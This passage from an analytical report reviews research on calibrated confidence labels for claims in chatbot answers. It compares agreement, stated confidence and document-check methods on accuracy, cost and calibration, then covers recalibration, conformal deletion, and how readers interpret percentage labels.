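The ECE was rarely below 0.1, so none of these numbers would be safe to print as percentages without recalibration. PageRank, a graph measure Google first used to rank web pages, is an extreme case. It ranked the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies nearly as well as agreement did, with an AUROC of 0.77, but its ECE was 0.71 because it divides a total of 1 among all the claims and answers in the network. Each claim therefore gets a tiny score even when it is almost certainly true.

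Agreement also had poor Brier scores. For GPT-4o's biographies, it scored 0.19. Since 79.2% of GPT-4o's claims there were correct, printing 79.2% beside every claim would have given a better (lower) score of 0.792 × 0.208, or about 0.165. On the science and geography questions, a constant label would have done about as well as raw agreement scores or better for all five models. Agreement scores still carry far more information than a constant label about which claims to doubt, but a provider would have to recalibrate them for their Brier scores to reflect that.

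### What happens if the doubtful half gets a flag

Claim counts are easier to picture than AUROC. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72% of the claims were true. When Bouchard and colleagues discarded the lower-scored half, about 90% of the remaining claims were true. For every 100 claims, they kept about 45 true claims and 5 false ones, and discarded about 27 true claims and 23 false ones.

| | True | False | Total |
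|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-scored half | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Lower-scored half | 27 | 23 | 50 |
| All claims | 72 | 28 | 100 |

If the system flagged the lower half instead of deleting it, it would catch 23 of the 28 false claims (82%), compared with 14 if it flagged half the claims at random. But 27 of the 50 flagged claims would be true, so more than half of a reader's checks would find no error. Deletion would remove those 27 true claims from the answer. Bouchard and colleagues also warn that deletion makes the answer look more certain while hiding the evidence of doubt.

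Some of the 28 may not be false. The grading rule marks a claim as unsupported if the Wikipedia article doesn't mention it, even when nothing contradicts it. Meyer and colleagues separated these cases when they audited 100 biography claims by DeepSeek Flash, a newer model, and found five that the article contradicted and 12 that it neither supported nor contradicted. All 17 would have counted as errors under the larger study's rule. That rule probably makes the study's scoring methods look somewhat worse than they are, since a true claim missing from Wikipedia can deserve a high score.

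Flags become less useful as models improve, even if the scores stay equally good. Of the 88 DeepSeek claims that Wikipedia could settle, 83 (94%) were true. Suppose a method flagged the same shares of true and false claims as in the table. Among 100 claims with six errors, it would flag about five of the errors and 35 true claims, so seven flags in eight would be false alarms. A provider would want to flag fewer claims, but would then miss more errors.

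### When a model is consistently wrong

Agreement measures whether a model repeats itself. If the training data contain a popular misconception, the model can repeat it in every fresh answer, and the false claim will score close to 1.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these cases in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 fresh answers all had the same meaning as the original wrong one. They tested semantic entropy, which measures agreement by grouping fresh answers by meaning and calculating how spread out they are across the groups. With four small open models and two sets of short questions, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors varied between answers, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. A figure below 0.5 means the false answers tended to look more reliable than the true ones. P(True) also did worse on self-consistent errors,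 but its AUROC fell less, to 0.53 to 0.75.

Larger models made fewer errors that varied between attempts, but the number of errors they repeated consistently stayed level or rose slightly. Checking whether repeated answers agree can catch only the first kind, so it has fewer errors to catch in larger models. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that over 68% of one class of confident errors persisted across ten fresh attempts. Among answers that two small models had given a probability of at least 95%, agreement had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.54, barely better than guessing.

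*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts errors by which method could have caught them. It classifies each error by whether the wrong answer changes between attempts and whether the model gave the answer's wording a high probability. Chauhan also worked on the Bouchard study.

| | Wrong answer changes | Wrong answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Agreement or a judge can catch it | Only an independent judge can catch it |
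| Low token probability | Any of these methods can catch it | Token probabilities or a judge can catch it |

The judge is another language model that assesses the answer. It has to be independent, because a model trained on similar data may share the misconception. Even an independent judge can't help if it lacks the same knowledge, a limit that Chauhan points out. On unanswerable questions for which models invented answers, the best scores of every kind had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

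Ordinary misconceptions are easier to detect. Tan and colleagues looked at questions that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong, and found that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. A provider could therefore catch many such errors by consulting another company's model. A chatbot that searches the web before answering may need more than a second model, since every new answer could draw on the same mistaken page.

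### Newer models may have reversed the ranking

All five models in the Bouchard study date from 2025 or earlier. In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions and found the opposite result: stated confidence separated correct answers from errors better than agreement between repeated answers did. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. When the models answered the questions three more times, all three new answers repeated the original error on four of the nine questions DeepSeek had gotten wrong and two of the eight Claude had gotten wrong.

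Part of this difference comes from the setup. Trivia answers are short, and a model only has to assess one at a time. Meyer and colleagues also used a cruder measure of agreement, the share of three fresh answers that match the original. It has only four possible scores (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), so many true and false answers tie. There were also only 17 errors in total, so a few chance results could shift the figures a lot.

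Their audit of biography claims is closer to what a mandate would need, but it is smaller than the older study. DeepSeek wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave each claim a confidence score. The AUROC was 0.884, well above any in the older study. Average confidence was 92% for supported claims and 83% for contradicted ones, so the false claims still looked fairly reliable. One of the five contradicted claims had a confidence of at least 90%.

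Hsiao provides some independent support from a different task, in which models rate summaries. Stated confidence came closer to human ratings with each generation of OpenAI models, while scores from token probabilities went up and down. Stated confidence has probably improved a good deal since the Bouchard study. It is still unclear whether it now beats agreement on long answers, because nobody appears to have tested both on current models with enough false claims to tell.

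### Checking claims against documents

A document check uses outside evidence, whereas all the earlier methods except the independent judge ask the model about itself. The system searches for passages relevant to a claim, and a judging model decides whether they support it. The judging model's probability that they do can serve as the confidence score. This method can catch a misconception that the model repeats consistently, if the search finds a reliable source that contradicts it.

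Studies usually measure judges by balanced accuracy, the average of two rates:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught)

The main test is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of about 29,000 claims paired with documents, on which guessing scores 50%. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports 78.1% for a small specialised model and 75.9% for GPT-4o. *GauntletScore* (2026), a newer checking system, averages about 79.5% over the collection's 11 datasets, but its results range from 91% on steps of reasoning to 60% on answers to experts' questions, which is not far above guessing.

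General models have improved little at this. Hsiao ran ten of them on nine of the datasets with the same basic prompt. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 both scored 81.3%, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 83.3%. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports 82.7% for OpenAI's gpt-6-sol on a related test of whether whole answers stuck to their sources. Borderline cases and disputed human labels may explain the plateau as much as the models do. Either way, a provider can't assume that a better model will fix the problem.

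The average can also hide large differences. In the test by Liu and colleagues, a cheap model called pplx had the same balanced accuracy as gpt-6-sol. Pplx is a decision model, which returns a verdict and a probability without writing any text. It missed 31.5% of the unsupported answers and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound ones. Gpt-6-sol missed only 5.9% but wrongly flagged 28.8%. If those rates held for single claims, the two would treat 100 claims with ten errors very differently:

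| Judge | Errors caught, of 10 | True claims wrongly flagged, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 9.4 | 25.9 |
| pplx | 6.9 | 2.9 |

Readers would probably find the second set of labels more useful because most of its flags would be right, but a hospital might prefer the first. A rule that set only a minimum balanced accuracy would treat the two sets as equal.

These tests also supply the document, but in practice the search may return nothing useful, or a page that is out of date or wrong. The judge scores only whether the page supports the claim, so a false claim that matches a bad page will get a high score.

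### Cost and delay

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) puts the cost of stated confidence at about one ordinary run of the model and that of agreement at k runs, where k is the number of fresh answers. For labels on each claim, the details matter more. A typical answer in the Bouchard study had about 25 claims. With ten fresh answers, the extra calls to a language model would be:

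| Method | Extra calls per answer |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence, written with the answer | 0 |
| Stated confidence, asked claim by claim | 26 |
| Agreement | 11 |
| Graph | 31 |
| Claim as question (five repeats) | 176 |
| Document check | 26, plus searches |

Each figure except the first includes one call to split the answer into claims. The calls differ greatly in length. Ten of the 11 calls for agreement each write a complete new answer, and the smaller entailment model must also make 25 × 10 = 250 comparisons. The graph method needs about 750 comparisons.

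Liu and colleagues list gpt-6-sol's current price as $10 per million output tokens, so a 200-token answer costs about 0.2 cents to write, and ten more such answers cost 2 cents. Writing a confidence score beside each of 25 claims might take 125 extra tokens, or about an eighth of a cent. Checking claims against documents with gpt-6-sol as the judge cost them about 0.41 cents per item, so 25 checks would cost roughly 10 cents, compared with less than a tenth of a cent using pplx. These figures exclude search fees and any hidden reasoning by the model that writes the answers.

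Scoring claims by agreement adds only two cents to each answer but makes it about 11 times as expensive. A service giving a billion such answers a day would pay an extra $20 million a day at list prices, though a provider's own costs are presumably lower.

The delay depends on how much work runs in parallel. A model can generate all the fresh answers at the same time, so producing several need not take much longer than producing one. The comparisons in the Bouchard study took about 18 seconds per answer on a single modest graphics chip (about 2.5 hours per model for 500 biographies), and more chips would cut this. Each document check took gpt-6-sol 2.0 seconds on average and pplx about 0.3 seconds, not counting the search. A chatbot could display its answer immediately and add the labels when they are ready, though some readers would have stopped reading by then.

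Providers can reduce the cost and time of scoring. Bouchard and colleagues found that using more than five fresh answers improved AUROC by less than 0.01, so a provider could halve the cost of scoring by agreement. *AGSC* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cut processing time by about 60% by avoiding some of the claim splitting. Liu and colleagues let a decision model handle the cases where it was confident and passed the rest to another model. On factual errors and faithfulness to sources, this matched or beat gpt-6-sol at 1% to 3% of its cost.

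Running document checks only on claims with low stated confidence would save money in the same way, but it would miss the errors the model makes with high confidence, which are the ones that most need an outside source. A provider that did this would at least need to also check a random sample of high-confidence claims.

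## Whether the scores match how often claims are true

A reader who sees "90%" beside a claim will take the number literally. The scores of 2025 models were rarely accurate enough for that, since their expected calibration error (ECE) on claims in long answers was seldom below 0.1. Tests from 2026 suggest that some newer models state their confidence more accurately. But calibration varies widely between companies' models, and a model that is well calibrated on one set of questions can be poorly calibrated on another.

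### Multiple-choice tests of early-2026 models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. The models chose one of four options and gave the probability that they were right. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, recalling a specific word from a well-known text, and facts that no model should know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

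The main measure was the Brier score. Someone who guesses at random among four options, and honestly states 25% each time, gets

0.25 × (1 − 0.25)² + 0.75 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.1875

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the best score, 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

Doing worse than the guesser doesn't prove that a model is poorly calibrated. A model with an accuracy between 25% and 75% would be perfectly calibrated if it stated its average accuracy as its confidence every time, but it would still do worse than the guesser. The evidence of poor calibration is clearer for Flash-Lite, which did much worse than 0.25, the score a model gets by always stating 50% confidence, whatever its accuracy.

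The best scores do reflect useful confidence levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence on every question. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right only 70.5% of the time. The volunteer still scored 0.105, almost level with the best models, by being better than Gemini at telling which answers were wrong.

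Within each generation, larger models had better scores than smaller ones. With more reasoning, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but it was slightly worse, at 0.121, at high effort. Newer models didn't always do better, and Flash-Lite did worse than Google's older 2.5 models. If labels were required, the worst ones would presumably come from the small, cheap models that companies choose for high-volume services.

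### Confidence when the model has to search for the answer

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models, five of them more recent, on work closer to a junior financial analyst's. The models searched a folder of invented company filings, memos and meeting minutes, then gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Sánchez asked each of 41 questions three times, both with only the relevant documents in the folder and with many irrelevant ones added.

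The table shows how the models did with the full folder. The two ECE columns are calculated from the published counts, with answers grouped into four confidence bands.

| Model | Answers stated at 90% or more | Average confidence in those | Share of those that were right | ECE, full folder | ECE, relevant documents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 118 of 123 | 98.4% | 81.4% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
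| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 81 of 118 | 93.5% | 88.9% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 85 of 122 | 93.1% | 91.8% | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 76 of 123 | 94.0% | 93.4% | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 103 of 114 | 99.0% | 79.6% | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 101 of 123 | 97.4% | 78.2% | 0.21 | 0.14 |

GPT-5.6-sol gave almost every answer a confidence score of about 98%, but about 82% of its answers were right. The high scores from Fable 5, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max were much closer to their actual accuracy, and these models used a wider range of scores. All ten answers that Qwen3.8-Max scored below 60% were wrong. All three models' scores were less reliable in the middle of the scale. When Fable 5 had the full folder, only 65% of the answers it scored between 80% and 89% were right.

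Adding irrelevant documents made calibration worse for all six models. Accuracy fell, and confidence did not fall far enough to match.

This is a small study by one author, and 123 answers to 41 questions provide less information than answers to 123 different questions would. The automatic grader could also mark "$8.4M" wrong when the expected answer was "$8.4 million". Two questions were defective, and the grading of another required a detail that the question didn't mention, which penalised models from three of the six companies. Under a provisional regrading, the share of wrong answers stated with at least 80% confidence fell from 72% to about 50%.

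These faults probably exaggerate GPT-5.6-sol's overconfidence, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. With only the relevant documents in the folder, the grader marked 21 of the model's 123 answers wrong. For the model's average confidence of 98.5% to be accurate, about 19 of those 21 would have to be grading errors. When Sánchez added the missing date formats, abbreviations and company names to the grader, it accepted 46 answers it had previously marked wrong across all twelve runs, or about four per run. Any ranking of the companies is much less reliable than the finding of overconfidence, and Sánchez declines to publish one.

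### How often the newest models guess

Neither study covers the models released in autumn 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, tests these on a related measure, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer.

The lowest rate Artificial Analysis lists is 4%, for two versions of Gemini 4. If a model with that rate did not answer 25 of 100 questions correctly, it would give one wrong answer and decline the other 24.

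A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model knows a lot. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the next lowest rate, at 8%. Fable 5.2 is the most accurate, at 79%, and GPT-6.2 Astra is second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but neither is among the three models with the lowest guessing rates. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean poor calibration, because a model could guess and honestly label the guess "30%". Models don't have to give a number in this test, so it can't show how accurate their confidence labels would be.

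### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

Models can be underconfident as well as overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But nearly all of them were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where their accuracy was 58.6%, and when judging whether someone else's answer was made up.

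Subjects differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built a test that varies only difficulty. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which that person will die, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability is calculated from US government life tables. For the narrowest range, the models stated an average chance of 34.2%, while the real figure was 9.6%. As the range widened, the models went from overconfident to underconfident.

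People show the same pattern. The simplest explanation for both people and models is that their confidence responds to difficulty, but not strongly enough, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, adjusted their confidence better. Their average ECE on the life-expectancy test was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

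The effect also appears in more recent models. Sánchez also gave five of the six companies' models a simple quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6-sol's average stated confidence was 97.9% and it was right 97.1% of the time, so the high confidence that was badly wrong for document searches was almost exactly right for charts. Fable 5 was also right 97.1% of the time, but its average stated confidence was only 89.3%.

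### What changes inside a long answer

In most of these tests, the model gives one answer at a time. A claim-level label also has to be accurate on the thirtieth claim in a long reply, when the model may already have made several mistakes.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, studied this by testing more than 50 models on tasks with long answers that software can check exactly. The tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting a program's output, and writing the complement of a DNA strand letter by letter. Each number or letter counts as one unit, so there is no dispute about how to split the answer or whether a unit is correct.

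Accuracy was higher early in an answer than later. When 15% of the preceding units were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. To test whether earlier errors caused later ones, Amit and colleagues edited the models' partial DNA answers, where one letter doesn't affect the correct value of the next. Adding errors made later letters less accurate, and correcting errors made them more accurate, though by a smaller amount. Length itself also reduced accuracy, but 95% of that drop had occurred by about the 67th unit.

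It seems doubtful that confidence fell along with accuracy, as good calibration would require, because confidence was a poor guide to where the errors were. When units were compared within a single answer, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing. This is arguably the most relevant measure for readers, who compare the labels within one answer. Pooling claims from many answers can give a higher AUROC simply because claims in easy answers get higher confidence scores than those in hard ones. Scores for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, separated right from wrong more clearly, but they can't identify which number in the row is wrong.

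These tasks are artificial, and an error in a matrix is different from a wrong date in a biography. But the tasks rule out bad grading as an explanation for the weak scores.

Reasoning made the models more accurate and reduced their ECE, but it made their confidence worse at separating right units from wrong ones. Further analysis suggested that ECE fell only because accuracy rose. If a model states 95% on everything and its accuracy rises from 80% to 92%, its ECE falls even though its confidence still doesn't separate right claims from wrong ones.

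*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of measuring confidence on 685,000 long scientific answers from up to 20 open models. Only agreement across ten attempts was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered on a few high values and, in ordinary chat models, had no visible relation to accuracy. Agreement did worse on claims in biographies, where its expected calibration error (ECE) was at least 0.10. This is probably because the paper scored only the final conclusion of each answer. Every attempt reaches a conclusion, but many leave out true minor details, which lowers the agreement on those details.

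### Models trust their own text too much

Some miscalibration comes from turning a raw language model into a chatbot. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared raw and chat versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions. For the smaller Llama 3.1 model, ECE rose from 0.066 in the raw version to 0.118 after chat training, and to 0.167 when the question was also put in the usual chat format. Accuracy improved at the same time.

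They then showed each chat model a question with an answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The answer was worded identically but appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as a message from the user. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when it appeared as the model's own reply, depending on how they asked. When they asked for a percentage, the difference was 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model and less than 2 points for the larger Llama model.

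A provider can easily reduce this bias by presenting each claim as if a user had written it before asking for a score. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this improved calibration without retraining. They tested fairly small open models, so the bias may be weaker in the largest commercial ones. Still, a regulator has reason to ask how a provider obtains its scores, since asking the model about "your answer" could raise every label on the page.

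### Rescaling the scores

The standard remedy for miscalibration is recalibration, which leaves the model itself alone. Both common formulas first convert a score s to log-odds:

L = ln(s / (1 − s))

A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, higher scores are positive and lower ones negative. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number T and converts the result back:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−L/T))

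If T is greater than 1, every score moves towards 50%. If T is below 1, every score moves away from it. Platt scaling has two adjustable numbers, a and b. Applied to log-odds, it is

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(aL + b)))

In both cases the provider chooses the numbers that make the new scores fit the known outcomes best.

The ten invented claims used earlier to explain calibration show the difference between Platt scaling and temperature scaling. Five claims had a score of 0.9, and 80% of them were true. The other five had a score of 0.6, and 40% of them were true. Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −0.81 corrects the scores to 0.8 and 0.4. Temperature scaling can't change 0.6 to 0.4 because it never moves a score across 0.5.

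As long as T and a are positive, neither formula changes the ranking of the claims, because a higher original score always produces a higher rescaled score. The AUROC therefore stays the same. Abbasli and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.765 for GPT-4o's trivia answers both before rescaling and after either formula. A few of their AUROCs for other models do change, so presumably something besides the rescaling differed in those tests.

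Rescaling can make the ranking slightly worse. Another common method sorts claims into bins by score and gives each claim the accuracy of its bin. Amit and colleagues found that this produced the lowest ECE of the methods they compared but harmed the ranking, presumably because claims in the same bin are tied.

To improve the ranking, a provider has to add information, such as each claim's topic. It could then fit one formula for medicine and another for geography. A medical claim at 90% might drop to 70% while a geographical claim at 85% rose to 88%, so the geographical claim would now rank higher. This works only if the software can recognise the topic and the provider has enough checked claims on each one.

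Rescaling would fix the ECE of a model like GPT-5.6-sol but achieve little else. The model gave almost all its answers in the document test a confidence of around 98%, so rescaling would move nearly all the labels to around 81%. This would be almost the same as giving every answer one uninformative label, which a law requiring only calibration would permit.

### When the questions change

A correction fitted on one kind of question can make scores less accurate on another. By a rough calculation from GPT-5.6-sol's results, a temperature of 2.8 would lower its typical score in the document test from 98.4% to 81%, which matches its accuracy there. On the chart quiz, the same correction would lower its score from 97.9% to 80%, although the original score was already close to its 97% accuracy.

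Abbasli and colleagues found that GPT-4o's claim-level ECE was 0.006 on trivia but 0.412 on questions built around misconceptions. Confidence labels on the misconception questions would be off by about 41 percentage points on average.

The two figures are not a clean comparison, because the scoring recipe also changed. The method mixes two signals, agreement across repeated answers and the confidence the model states when asked to check a claim:

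score = α × agreement + (1 − α) × stated confidence

The trivia result depended entirely on agreement (α = 1), while the misconception result depended entirely on stated confidence (α = 0). Some of the difference between the results may therefore come from using different signals rather than different questions.

The cause of the failure is also uncertain. Abbasli and colleagues attribute it to fluent, confident claims that are wrong, as one would expect with misconceptions, but their other results suggest that much of the miscalibration may have been too little confidence in true claims. On the same questions, temperature scaling gave an ECE of 0.118 and a Brier score of only 0.027. With an AUROC below 0.5, a Brier score that low is hard to get unless nearly all the answers were marked right or nearly all were marked wrong. A separate measure of how many errors remain as low-scoring answers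 are dropped was close to zero, which points to nearly all being marked right. The labels would be badly wrong for readers either way, but a provider would need to know whether confidence was too high or too low to correct them.

In the trivia result, the claim scores with the near-perfect ECE had an AUROC of 0.623, compared with 0.765 for GPT-4o's simple answer-level scores. A provider choosing a method on ECE alone would have picked the one that was worse at identifying errors.

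In real use, conditions such as the user's location and the date change constantly. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that most answers were accurate, but some chatbots gave outdated figures as current or changed their answers between days. Several also described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A claim about voting rules can be true for a reader in England and false for one in Northern Ireland, so a single confidence percentage can't be right for both unless the claim names the place. The date matters too, because a correction fitted to the scores in spring doesn't account for a benefit rate that changed in summer.

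The wording of the request for confidence also matters, because equivalent prompts can move some scores across a threshold. A larger gap is the lack of evidence for languages other than English. Both the *Confidence Bench* questions and those of Michael and colleagues were in English, so good results on them don't show that claims labelled 90% would be true as often in Portuguese or Hindi. A provider would need checked claims in each language to find out, and these are likely to be scarcest in the languages the model handles worst.

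### Training a model to state honest confidence

Instead of correcting the scores afterwards, a developer can reward the model for accurate confidence during training. The Brier score is a natural basis for the reward, because it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being true and the model states c. The expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − c)² + 0.3 × c²

If a model believes a claim is 70% likely to be true, its expected squared-error penalty is lowest, at 0.21, when it states 70% confidence. Stating 100% would raise the expected penalty to 0.30. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating the probability it believes.

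It is difficult to train a model to give confidence scores that match how often its claims are true in long answers. *Think Through Uncertainty*, which describes a method for training models to attach confidence to each claim, identifies two problems. First, training compares several attempts at the same answer, and these differ mainly in which claims they contain. Those differences obscure the part of the reward that depends on confidence. Second, when training rewards both accuracy and confidence that matches accuracy, a model that becomes more accurate can get most of the reward by giving every claim a high score.

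The method therefore trains for the two goals separately. Software takes an answer, checks its claims and produces a second version with the same claims but better confidence scores. The model first learns to prefer the corrected version. Training then rewards true claims, but leaves out the parts of the text that express confidence, so the model isn't rewarded for changing them.

The results are mixed. The next table compares the original model with the fully trained one on two tests of long answers.

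| Measure | FactBench, before | FactBench, after | Biographies, before | Biographies, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.541 | 0.667 | 0.691 | 0.676 |
| ECE | 0.162 | 0.136 | 0.124 | 0.189 |

On FactBench, a collection of general requests for information, both measures improved, and rescaling could not have produced the better AUROC. On biographies both got worse, even though the share of true claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%. *Think Through Uncertainty* shows that the confidence training helped compared with the stage just before it, when the ECE was 0.438, but didn't fully undo the harm from earlier training.

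A provider could still rescale the trained model's scores, so the higher ECE on biographies is less serious than it looks. A mandate would be difficult to apply in practice because only the developer can do this kind of training. A hospital or newspaper that rents a model has to accept the confidence levels that the developer's training produced, and later training for another purpose could change them without warning.

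### Removing claims until an error rate holds

Another approach, conformal prediction, uses scores to choose what to leave out, and its mathematical guarantee holds even if the scores are badly calibrated. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) describes the general method with a patient who might have disease A, B, C or D. An ordinary system names the most likely disease, while a conformal one gives each patient a list, such as B or D. At least 95% of these lists include the right disease. Raising that percentage makes the lists longer.

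For text, the equivalent is to delete doubtful claims. A provider that wanted at least 90% of its answers to contain no false claims could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 answers whose claims people have already checked.
2. For each answer, find the cut-off it needs, which is the score of its highest-scoring false claim (or 0 if it has none). Keeping only claims above that score would leave nothing false.
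3. Sort the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the 90th.
4. In every new answer, delete all claims that score at or below that value.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new answer is the same sort of answer as the other 99, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 100. The chance that it is no higher than the 90th value is therefore at least 90%, whether or not a score of 0.8 means that a claim is 80% likely to be true.

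But bad scores force the provider to delete more claims. If more than a tenth of the checked answers contain a misconception with a score of 0.99, the cut-off will be at least 0.99 and most true claims will be deleted too. The guarantee would hold even if every claim were deleted, because an empty answer contains no false claims. A less strict version limits the average share of false claims instead, but it also removes many claims. In the Gemini biographies discussed earlier, raising the share of true claims from 72% to about 90% meant discarding half of all claims, and more than half of the discarded claims were true.

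The 90% is also an average over all answers, so the rate can differ widely between topics. If four in five questions are about geography and the rest are about medicine, the average will be 90% when 97.5% of the geography answers are free of errors but only 60% of the medical answers are. The provider could set a separate cut-off for medicine, but it would have to check a separate set of medical answers.

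The guarantee depends on new questions resembling the ones used to set the cut-off. As an example of a mismatch, Bellotti and Zhao describe a credit model built on older, mostly male cardholders and then applied to younger people and more women. A chatbot's users and the topics they ask about change all the time, and a provider could update its model without repeating the 99 checks. Although the mathematics is sound, Bellotti and Zhao recommend testing whether the promised rate holds in practice.

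Conformal deletion would not satisfy a duty to label every claim. The remaining claims share one guarantee about the system's answers in general, and none has its own probability. A reader would see a shorter answer with fewer errors, but would not know which claims to check.

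## How readers interpret a confidence label

A perfectly calibrated label can still mislead readers who misunderstand what it measures. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) used interviews, a survey and a large experiment, all in the United States, to study how people understand such labels. Most of the team worked at Meta, which runs its own chatbot.

### Four meanings of "85% confident"

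The team interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Each saw mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a medicine's side effects, with labels such as "85%" on one reply and "30%" on another. All of them wanted to know how confident the system was, but they disagreed about what the number measured. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was right, and others as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

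Eight young people can't show how common each reading is, but the differences are large. For the Eiffel Tower answer, the expected share of true claims is the average of the four scores, 80%. If the claims are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is much lower:

0.98 × 0.93 × 0.45 × 0.84 ≈ 0.34

The same answer could also deserve 100% for fidelity if its source made the same mistake about the first sketch.

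When a label applies to one simple claim, readers are less likely to think "45%" means that 45% of the text is correct. They may still think it measures how well the claim matches its source, but a claim can match its source and be false. They may also believe that the AI has checked the claim, as easily as they would for a whole answer.

### What the survey and the experiment found

The survey covered 1,000 adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. For health advice, 79% thought it important to know when the AI was unsure, compared with 77% for legal matters, 72% for financial planning and 42% for role-playing and games. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among their least used ways of checking an answer; they more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources.

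These findings are compatible, since asking for a rating takes effort and reading a printed label takes almost none. But people may also avoid asking because they don't trust a chatbot to rate itself, in which case they would distrust a compulsory label too. The survey can't distinguish between these two explanations.

In the experiment, 5,151 people each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose five times too high. The screenshot showed no indicator, source icons, or high or low confidence in one of several formats, depending on the group.

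People rated the accuracy of answers marked high confidence at 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, and those marked low confidence at 3.62. The gap is less than 4% of the scale's range. Low-confidence answers still scored well above the midpoint, even though the "low" label was 30% for some participants. Whether an answer was correct changed its rating by almost exactly the same amount.

The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. Across right and wrong answers, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence label and 0.41 among those who had seen a low one. Learning that the answer was wrong cut trust by 1.42 points on average, so the error mattered far more than the label. Warren and colleagues conclude that confidently labelled errors do the most damage, though the larger fall after a high label may partly reflect higher initial trust. Providers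 therefore have mixed incentives, because a high label makes a slightly better first impression but loses more trust if the answer is wrong.

This study is limited evidence about a labelling law. Each participant saw one static screenshot, with a label on the whole answer, and rated their impressions without having to act on them. No participant saw 98% beside one claim and 45% beside the next, a contrast that may be the most useful feature of claim-level labels. Experiments that measure whether readers check claims and what they decide are better evidence.

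### Turning words into numbers

Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to "high" or "low" because percentages seemed more exact. Research on probability words supports this preference. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists the median percentages that people gave for common phrases and the spread of their answers. The median was 70% for "probably", give or take 13 points, and 50% for "about even", give or take 5. People disagreed more about negative words such as "improbable", which had a median of 10% and a spread of 17.5 points.

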